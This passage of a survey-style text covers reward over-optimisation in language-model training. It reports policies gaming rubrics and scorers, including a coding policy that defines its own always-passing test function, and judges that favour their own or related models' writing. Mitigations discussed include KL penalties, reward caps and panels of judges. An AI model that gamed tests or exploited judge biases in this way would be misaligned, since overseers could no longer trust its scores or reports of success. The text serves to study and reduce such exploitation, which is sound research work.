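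The repairs require many model calls for each prompt, but only once, before training begins. The same model fills every role except the verifier's, so a fault it can't recognise may pass through every stage. A better rubric can't stop the training judge from misapplying it. The method also suits some criteria better than others, because a quality judge can confirm that a pitch invents an award but can't easily confirm that it would bore a particular viewer.

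*ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tests generated rubrics but doesn't offer a way to fix them. Its 169 tasks can't be completed honestly, because each requires a conclusion that the supplied documents don't support. Each task comes with a certificate, which lists what an honest answer must and must not claim. The model that writes the rubric sees the question and the documents but not the certificate.

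One task requires a single percentage for the chance that ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes, but its documents report no prevention trials. A rubric written by a Claude Sonnet model gave full marks on one criterion for "0.0%", as if no evidence meant no effect. An answer that asserted this figure scored 100 out of 100, while an honest answer explaining that the documents don't allow any estimate scored 36.

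In the main test, Claude Opus 5 read each rubric and wrote an answer to maximise the score. Claude Haiku 4.5 graded this attack and an honest answer, and Opus 5 then checked the attack against the certificate. A rubric counted as exploited if the attack violated the certificate and scored at least as high as the honest answer. Across eleven rubric-writing models, this happened on 8% to 26% of 150 tasks. On 45 tasks chosen for their difficulty, the range was 36% to 98%, while rubrics based on the certificates were never exploited. Telling the rubric writers to reward faithful use of the evidence lowered the rates for three models, but only from 36% to 22%, 42% to 36% and 67% to 49%.

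These figures depend heavily on which model checks the answers. Qin and colleagues kept 45 rubrics, attacks and scores fixed and changed only the model that looked for violations. The exploitation rate was 33% with Opus 5, 67% with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 76% with GPT-5.6 Sol. The other two models flagged all 15 attacks that Opus 5 had flagged. However, the three models could agree and still be wrong, because they all worked from the same certificates, which may have been faulty. An audit found that some of the supposedly honest answers broke their own certificates' rules.

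The attacker could also read the rubric, whereas a policy in training has to discover the rubric's weaknesses by trial and error. The test therefore measures which exploits are available, but not how soon a policy would find them. It takes several model calls per rubric and requires carefully checked documents. It also covers only claims that go beyond the evidence, so a rubric could pass and still reward padding or flattery.

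### Limiting how far the policy moves

A KL penalty limits how much a policy changes, whether the changes are good or bad. The only properties of a response in the formula for the best policy are its starting probability and its reward, so a larger $\beta$ weakens the effect of reward points whether they were deserved or given by mistake.

In the coding tasks in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a policy could cheat by defining its own test function that always reported success. Without a penalty, it did so in 49.8% of its responses under the prompt used in training. A heavier KL penalty suppressed the cheating, largely because it let the policy change so little that its accuracy stayed within 3 points of the untrained model's.

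*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) calls the KL penalty alone inadequate to prevent exploitation. KL divergence also isn't a good measure of how hard a policy has optimised its reward. Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that best-of-$n$ sampling earned nearly the highest reward possible at each KL divergence, while policies trained with PPO and GRPO earned substantially less. Some of the penalised change in those policies therefore doesn't raise the reward.

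The penalty prevents some improvement and does not correct any of the scorer's errors. Coste and colleagues' results suggest using it alongside better scorers, since a small penalty was enough to prevent over-optimisation once the ensemble had removed some of the errors.

Early stopping ends training when a reference score starts to fall. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes an algorithm that looks for this "hacking threshold". The ResearchQA run showed that stopping in time can preserve far more quality than dropout does. But the reference grading costs money, and a fault that the reference judge doesn't detect won't trigger a stop.

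Stopping at the peak also leaves in place any exploits the policy has already learned. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run, many of the weak judge's new credits were already wrong at the first measurement.

A joint reward adds another difficulty because each score stops being a useful guide at a different value, as Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) point out in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*. If the precision score stops reflecting real accuracy at training step 200 but the appeal score remains useful until step 600, any single stopping point is wrong for at least one of them.

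### Stopping each reward at a set level

Moskovitz and colleagues instead limit each score at its proxy point, the value beyond which a higher score goes with lower quality. To find these points, they trained GPT-2 to continue everyday conversations using two scores, one for how closely a reply matched the wording of a reference reply and one for whether it had the same intent, such as asking a question. They used an average of other text measures as the reference score for quality.

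When training used either score alone, the reference score rose and then fell. A surface fitted to the results from both kinds of run had its highest point away from the two separate proxy points, which the paper attributes to the correlation between the scores. Safe levels for precision and appeal found in separate experiments may therefore be wrong for training on both.

One version of the method keeps the policy as close as possible to the starting model while requiring each score to reach its proxy point. It adjusts the weights with multipliers like those described earlier. If a score only has to be at least its proxy point, its weight drops to zero once it gets there, but the score may keep rising as training improves the others. If the score has to equal its proxy point, the weight can become negative and push the score back down.

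The method improved evaluation scores, but finding the proxy points took several training runs with repeated reference grading. A variant that needs less compute searches for them during a single run. Neither version controls how the policy reaches its target. If the proxy point for precision is 0.7, a policy can reach it by describing the film accurately or by copying the description.

The experiment used simple scores and a small, old model. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) later adapted the method to a reward model built on a language model.

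A simpler method caps each text's reward, replacing any reward above a limit with the limit itself. With a cap of 3, pitches that score 3.1 and 6 both receive 3, so training does not favour the second even if it is better. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) finds that such caps reduce exploitation but sometimes give worse results than the uncapped reward. Its alternative uses a threshold optimised for each prompt.

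*IR³* (2026) applies the limit more narrowly. It splits an estimate of the reward into a clean part and a part that comes from exploited features, and one of its methods uses a multiplier to enforce a ceiling on only the second part. This comes closer to separating good changes from bad ones, but only if the split is right, because the ceiling doesn't apply to an exploited feature that the method classes as clean.

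## Judges that favour their own style

Teams with access to one strong family of models often use it for everything. One model writes the sample texts and judges them, and a smaller model from the same family is trained as the policy. This is convenient, but if the judge overrates text that resembles its own, every stage of training pushes the policy towards the judge's style. Adding criteria doesn't help much if the same judge scores them all.

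### What counts as self-preference

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to overrate text written by itself or by related models. Suppose a judge gives its own pitch for *Frozen* 8 out of 10 and a rival's pitch 6. Several things could explain the gap:

- Justified preference: the judge's pitch is better, and careful readers would also give the two pitches 8 and 6.
- Self-preference in the narrow sense: readers would give both pitches 6, and the judge adds two points only to its own.
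- Family preference: the judge also adds points to pitches by its relatives, such as a smaller model from the same developer.
- Preference leakage: the judge adds points to pitches by a student, meaning a model that learned from text by the judge or one of its relatives. The student itself may come from another company.

A judge's ability to recognise its own text is separate from its tendency to favour it. A judge could identify its own pitch every time and still grade it fairly, or overrate it without recognising it. An early study by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) linked the two. According to *Breaking the Mirror* (Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), the study's main findings were that leading models of the time both recognised and favoured their own outputs, that the bias grew with the ability to recognise them, and that fine-tuning could strengthen both.

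Later studies have tried harder to rule out cases where a judge prefers its own answers because they are better. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that comparing two models' raw preferences can mislead. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct preferred its own answers to those of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct 52.3% of the time, while Llama preferred Qwen's answers 50.0% of the time. A vote of three uninvolved models favoured Qwen's answers 54.5% of the time, so Qwen had, if anything, underrated its own answers, even though the gap between the two judges looks like a small bias in its favour.

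### Tests with known answers

The best control for quality is a task that a program can check. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) used two benchmarks of this kind in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*. The first, IFEval, has 541 prompts with instructions such as "no commas". The second was LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, from which they took 177 problems and turned each of the 5,685 tests into a rubric item. Twelve models from five families wrote answers and then judged all twelve models' answers, one rubric item at a time.

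The researchers looked only at items that a text had failed and counted how often each judge passed them anyway. Their self-preference ratio divides a judge's rate of false passes on its own text by its average rate on text from unrelated models. If a judge wrongly passes 15% of the failed items in its own text and 10% of those in the other models' text, the ratio is 1.5. General leniency raises both rates, so it doesn't by itself push the ratio above 1.

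According to the abstract, judges can be over 50% more likely to pass a failed item when the text is their own, but the size of this bias differed greatly between tasks. On IFEval, eleven of the twelve ratios were above 1, but the highest was 1.47 and only two judges were clearly biased. On LiveCodeBench, six judges had ratios above 1.5. The table shows half of the judges, and its last two columns cover the medical benchmark HealthBench.

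| Judge | Ratio, IFEval | Ratio, LiveCodeBench | Ratio, HealthBench | Points added to own HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.47 | 20.15 | 1.54 | +4.63 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 1.30 | 5.97 | 1.00 | −1.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 1.78 | 0.93 | +1.52 |
| Qwen3 235B | 1.30 | 0.83 | 1.12 | +0.22 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 | 1.34 | 0.71 | −0.19 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.03 | 1.54 | 1.16 | +10.90 |

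GPT-5's ratio of 20 partly reflects its skill. Its verdicts on code were right 97% of the time, so it rarely passed other models' failures, and dividing by a very small rate gives a large ratio. The mistakes of a model that programs well may also be harder to spot. To test this, Pombal and colleagues compared only programs that the twelve judges had found about equally hard to grade. GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 at three of the four levels of difficulty and fell to zero at the easiest. GPT-oss-120B's ratio was only 1.13 on the hardest programs, so difficulty may explain more of its ratio.

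The bias on code may have little to do with style. A model that misunderstands a problem when writing a program will probably misunderstand it again when judging the program, and so mark it as passing tests that it fails. Pombal and colleagues did find a link with recognition. Among the nine open models, the ratio was 1.88 for code that judges identified as their own and 0.72 for their own code that they didn't identify. But code that follows a model's usual habits is probably both easier for it to recognise and more likely to contain its usual mistakes, so recognition may not be the cause of the bias.

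### Tests without known answers

HealthBench has no program to check the answers, so Pombal and colleagues used a majority vote of five judges, one from each family, as the reference. They measured how far each judge's scores for a model differed from the reference, after subtracting that judge's average difference. Gemma 3 4B, the least accurate of the twelve judges on this benchmark, gave itself the largest bonus, 10.9 points out of 100. It also gave two larger Gemma models 8.5 and 5.8 extra points. GPT-5's bonus to itself of 4.6 points is more worrying, since people might well use GPT-5 as a judge and such a margin could change the ranking of leading models. Five of the twelve judges slightly underrated themselves.

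The reference vote included GPT-oss-120B, which may share some of GPT-5's bias. Leaving GPT models out of the vote raised GPT-5's ratio from 1.54 to about 1.67. Comparing GPT-5 only with models of similar quality lowered the ratio to 1.38, so some of the original figure probably reflected the quality of GPT-5's answers. Judges also favoured themselves more on items about communication than on items about accuracy or following instructions. This is a concern for appeal and personalisation, which are closer to communication.

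In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) controlled for quality by comparing only answers that seemed equally good. Twenty models answered 100 questions, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer from 0 to 10. Two answers counted as equal if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25. Each of the twenty models then compared its own answers with similarly rated answers from other models, in both orders. To measure self-preference, they took the rate at which a model chose its own answer both times and subtracted the rate at which it chose a designated answer both times when neither was its own.

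LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer 74.1% of the time against a baseline of 43.4%, a bias of 30.7 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own answer 19.3% of the time against a baseline of 42.2%, a bias of −22.9 points. Of the 20 models, eight favoured their own text, nine favoured other models' text, and three were close to neutral.

Subtracting the baseline can't remove general tastes, such as a liking for long answers, although Yang and colleagues believe it removes these too. The baseline includes each pair twice, once with each answer as the designated one. It therefore equals half the rate at which the judge makes the same choice in both orders, whatever features guide that choice. A judge that likes long answers from anyone will appear to favour itself if it writes long answers and to disfavour itself if it writes short ones. Some of the measured bias, in both directions, may come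 from tastes like this. The difference between self-preference and general taste matters less in training, where a policy can earn the extra points by adopting the favoured style, whether or not that style is the judge's own.

The studies disagree about whether better models are fairer judges. Chen and colleagues compared each judge's win rate for its own answers with the win rate those answers received in a vote of three models. The gap was 41.7 points for a Qwen model with half a billion parameters and 2.1 points for one with 14 billion. Yang and colleagues found no clear relation between bias and the quality of a model's answers, and six of their 13 most discerning judges clearly favoured themselves. Very small models may be poor judges of any text, which would explain why the gap shrinks so much as they grow. The trend may not continue among large models.

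All these reference scores contain errors. People agreed with the vote of Chen and colleagues on 74 of 100 pairs. They agreed with Yang and colleagues on whether two answers were equally good in 79.8% of deliberately difficult cases. A bias of two or three points is therefore much less certain than one of thirty.

### Preference leakage

In AI feedback, the policy has often already learned from text written by the judge's model family, as the film recommender had. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested how this affects a judge's verdicts. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts, then trained a separate copy of a small model, such as Mistral 7B, on each set of answers. The three large models then judged head-to-head comparisons between the trained copies.

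The leakage score measures how far each judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the average of the two judges' win rates for that student. Suppose each judge picks its own student 62% of the time and the other student 38%. Each student's average win rate is then 50%, and 62 is 24% above 50, so the score is 24%.

| Judges and their students | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
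| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

Every large score in the table involves Gemini. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 may have had such similar preferences that favouring their own students made little difference to the score. The score measures how much two judges disagree in favour of their own students, but the main experiment had no independent measure of quality, so the score can't show which judge is wrong.

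Leakage was smaller when the judge was less closely related to the model that wrote the training text. With the GPT-4o and Gemini students, it was 23.6% when the same model did both jobs, 8.9% when the judge was a close relative of the writer, and 2.8% when it was a much older relative. Leakage rose steadily with the share of the training text that came from the judge's side, and there was no threshold below which it disappeared.

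Judges shown one text at a time recognised their own students with an accuracy of 41% to 53%, little better than chance. A small classifier could tell which of three students had written a text 82.4% of the time, so the students had evidently picked up distinctive habits. The clearest evidence that style plays a part came from rewriting the students' answers to remove those habits. In a later test with a newer Gemini judge, this lowered the leakage between GPT-4o and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%.

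The result closest to reinforcement learning comes from direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected texts without a separate reward model. The student first learned from human-written text and then wrote its own answers, and the large models only chose between them. The leakage score was 5.2%, compared with 23.6% when the student copied a large model's text. A judge therefore seems to pass on less of its style through its choices than through its writing. The film recommender's policy learned from both PaLM2-L's writing and its choices.

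### How training enlarges a small bonus

In an evaluation, a style bonus of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 moves a model's score by at most 0.05. Training can turn the same bonus into a much larger change in the text. Under the best policy with a KL penalty of weight $\beta$, a bonus of $b$ multiplies the odds of the favoured style by

$$e^{b/\beta}$$

provided that texts with and without the style earn the same reward otherwise. With $b = 0.05$, the factor is $e^{0.5}$, or about 1.65, when $\beta$ is 0.1. When $\beta$ is 0.02, it is $e^{2.5}$, or about 12.

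| Share of texts with the style before training | After, $\beta = 0.1$ | After, $\beta = 0.02$ |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8% | 39% |
| 20% | 29% | 75% |
| 50% | 62% | 92% |

A bonus of this size is realistic, since GPT-5's 4.6 points on HealthBench would be 0.046 on a scale from 0 to 1. But a bias found by comparing different models doesn't carry over directly to training, which compares a policy's texts only with each other. The bonus affects training only if some of those texts receive more of it than others.

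This makes the effect of a related judge harder to predict. A policy that already writes like its judge may get nearly the same bonus for every text. A policy from another family, whose texts vary more in how closely they match the judge's style, could gain more by changing its style. Self-preference measured by comparing models is therefore a warning about training, but comparing different versions of the same policy's text would be a better measurement.

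The calculation also describes the end point of training, which real runs may not reach. Pombal and colleagues expect self-preference to speed up exploitation and make training plateau sooner, but they leave testing this to future work. CHERRL's experiments with planted biases showed that a policy can learn to exploit features such as a warm tone, although the bonus in those experiments was 0.5, ten times the one in this example.

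### What has happened in training

Most training experiments that come close to this problem concern something other than style. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether a judge can pass on a hidden trait through its scores alone. Their policies, with one to two billion parameters, wrote lists of invented words or numbers under rules that excluded animal names. The judge was a copy of the policy's starting model that had been given a favourite animal, for example by the instruction "You love elephants". The reward was the log probability that the judge assigned to each list.

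Each policy had a twin trained with a judge that had a different favourite animal. After 80 GRPO updates, the researchers compared how probable the two animals' names had become in each twin's statements about its favourite animal. In 17 of the 46 usable settings, the twins differed in the direction of their judges' favourites, and the difference remained significant after correction for multiple testing. The preference passed from judge to policy through accidental features. A judge slightly preferred invented words that shared letters with its favourite animal's name, and judges with different favourites preferred numbers of different sizes.

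The effects were small. A typical one changed the odds between the two names by about 7%, and few settings showed any change in the policies' answers. But the cause is fairly clear, because removing only the difference between the two judges' scores also removed the transfer in both settings where Kim and Choi tried it. They also used judges that favoured rude, harsh or persuasive answers. Some of these traits appeared in the policy's descriptions of itself, but two of the six effects still present at the end of training went in the opposite direction to the judge's preference.

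Transfer weakened when the judge was a different model. No setting met the same standard with a judge from the other family. None of the 16 combinations with 8-billion-parameter judges met it either, even when the judge came from the policy's own family. These judges still expressed the trait in their scores, but they favoured different lists, which moved the policy in other directions. An effect this small could have been present but undetected. The results concern hidden traits in meaningless text, so they show that a judge's incidental preferences can transfer to a policy, but not that the policy learns to write in the judge's style.

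*Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (Tan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) studies policies that reward themselves. In one common method, the policy answers a question many times and treats the most frequent answer as correct. Suppose that of 16 answers, ten say 42, four say 45 and two say 40, and the right answer is 45. The ten answers of 42 earn 1 and the four right ones earn 0, so 14 of the 16 rewards are wrong. Training then makes the policy more likely to answer 42, which enlarges the wrong majority in the next round.

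Tan and colleagues found that over-rewarding wrong answers did more harm than under-rewarding right ones. They pooled answers from several different policies, which improved results by 6.2% over the best self-rewarding method. Self-rewarding can fail in the same way as GPT-5 does when it passes its own faulty code, because the model repeats as judge the mistake it made as writer. The mistake is about correctness, so changing the style of the answers would not fix it.

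Song and colleagues trained their dementia-care model, a Qwen3.5 policy with 9 billion parameters, against a Qwen3.5 judge with 397 billion. To rule out a style shared by the policy and judge as the reason for good results, they took their final scores from Claude Opus 4.7 and made a further check with DeepSeek-V3.2. This makes the reported gains more credible, but it doesn't measure whether the Qwen judge rewarded Qwen-like phrasing during training. That would require training a second policy against a judge from another family and comparing how the two policies write.

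The shopping summariser described earlier hints at what such a comparison might find. Reinforcement learning raised its fit scores from the training judge about twice as much as those from another judge. Style may explain part of that difference, but so could any other quirk of the training judge.

### The film recommender as a closed family

In the 2023 system, one model family wrote the sample pitches, made the comparisons used to train the appeal and personalisation scorers, and supplied the policy. PaLM2-L wrote both pitches in each comparison, so its choices couldn't favour its own writing over another author's, but they could favour some of its own habits over others. The personalisation scorer could learn those habits even more directly, because some of its training pairs automatically counted PaLM2-L's rewrite as the winner. The precision scorer was less exposed because it learned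 from texts labelled for entailment, not from PaLM2-L's choices.

On the published scale, a habit that raised the appeal score by half a point would add 0.05 to the joint reward, since appeal had a weight of 0.1. P4LM's average appeal score rose by more than four points, so a half-point bonus could easily go unnoticed. Jeong and colleagues don't report $\beta$, so we can't tell whether that bonus would have made the habit slightly more common or nearly universal.

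PaLM2-L's own pitches scored well below P4LM's on appeal, which counts against a simple bias towards PaLM2-L. But a policy trained on a model's preferences can satisfy them more fully than the model itself does, so P4LM may still have exaggerated features that PaLM2-L favoured. The human ratings didn't cover P4LM, so they can't show whether it did.

The study did not measure self-preference or preference leakage. The researchers could have had a model from another family rewrite 200 pitches without changing their facts, then compared how the scorers' results and people's ratings changed. They could also have trained a second appeal scorer on another model family's choices. If its scores for P4LM had risen much less than the original scorer's, some of the reported gain in appeal would have been specific to PaLM2-L.

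### Which remedies help

Warning a judge about self-preference doesn't seem to reduce it. A reminder corrected none of the judge's biased choices in an experiment by Barzdukas and colleagues, and the bias was slightly higher with a similar prompt in Li and colleagues' experiment. Having the judge reason more didn't help either in tests by Pombal and colleagues.

The simplest change is to use a judge from another family. This avoids the closest relationships, which produced the most leakage, and Kim and Choi's results also support it. But Gemini may have been trained on GPT's text, or both on similar sources, and developers rarely publish enough about their training data to check this. An unrelated judge also has its own preferences, which the policy can learn instead.

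Averaging scores across a panel of judges dilutes a bias that only one of them has. If one of five judges adds 0.05 for a style and the other four are neutral, the average bonus is 0.01. At $\beta = 0.02$, this multiplies the odds of the style by 1.65, compared with 12 if the biased judge scored alone. If all five judges add the same bonus, averaging does not reduce it.

Pombal and colleagues' panel of judges from five families reduced GPT-5's ratio on code from 20.2 to 4.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 1.78 to 1.29. On IFEval, the reductions were too small to distinguish from chance. A majority needs three votes, so the remaining bias towards GPT-5's code must involve failures that at least two other judges also missed, perhaps because GPT-5's mistakes are hard to spot.

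The paper also attributes most of the panel's benefit to accurate judges. The regression it cites does not support this, because that regression predicts the average of the members' individual ratios, and more accurate members had higher ratios.

Chen and colleagues controlled for style by rewriting the texts in a common style before the judge saw them, which reduced the bias of Llama-3.1-8B from 18.7 to 7.2 points and that of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 8.4 to 5.9. Some bias remained, so the content of the answers probably matters too. This method does not always reduce bias. On comparisons with human labels, Li and colleagues found that paraphrasing slightly increased GPT-4's bias towards its students, from 17.8 to 18.7 points. Adjusting the judge's scores with a separate set of examples reduced the bias to 7.3 points, although the adjustment might need repeating as a policy's writing changes.

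In a joint reward, style control suits some criteria better than others. Rewriting a pitch in plain language before checking its facts removes nothing that the precision score should measure, as long as the rewrite is faithful. But a pitch's appeal depends partly on its style. If the appeal scorer receives only rewritten pitches, it can't reward the policy for good prose or penalise it for dull prose.

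Judging one quality at a time is closer to what a joint reward already does, but it does not guarantee fairness. Yang and colleagues had four biased judges compare answers separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then took the majority of the five verdicts. Bias fell by 31.5% on average, but that average includes a 69.9% fall for LongCat-Flash-Chat, and the other three judges averaged less than 20%. Pombal and colleagues found slightly more self-preference when judges checked criteria one at a time than when they saw the whole list.

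The most direct intervention changes the judge's activations, the internal values it computes as it reads. Barzdukas and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct compare its own news summaries with GPT-3.5's, and had three other models vote on which choices were justified. They then added a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the activations. The best vectors reversed 97% of the judge's unjustified choices of its own summary, but also reversed 47% to 93% of its justified ones.

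Suppose a judge chooses its own summary 100 times, and 60 of those choices are justified. A vector that reverses 97% of the unjustified choices and 93% of the justified ones lowers the number of correct verdicts from 60 to 43, because it mostly makes the judge pick the other summary, whether or not the original choice was justified. Fine-tuning the judge on labelled examples reversed 49% of the unjustified choices but only 11% of the justified ones, which would raise the number of correct verdicts to 73.
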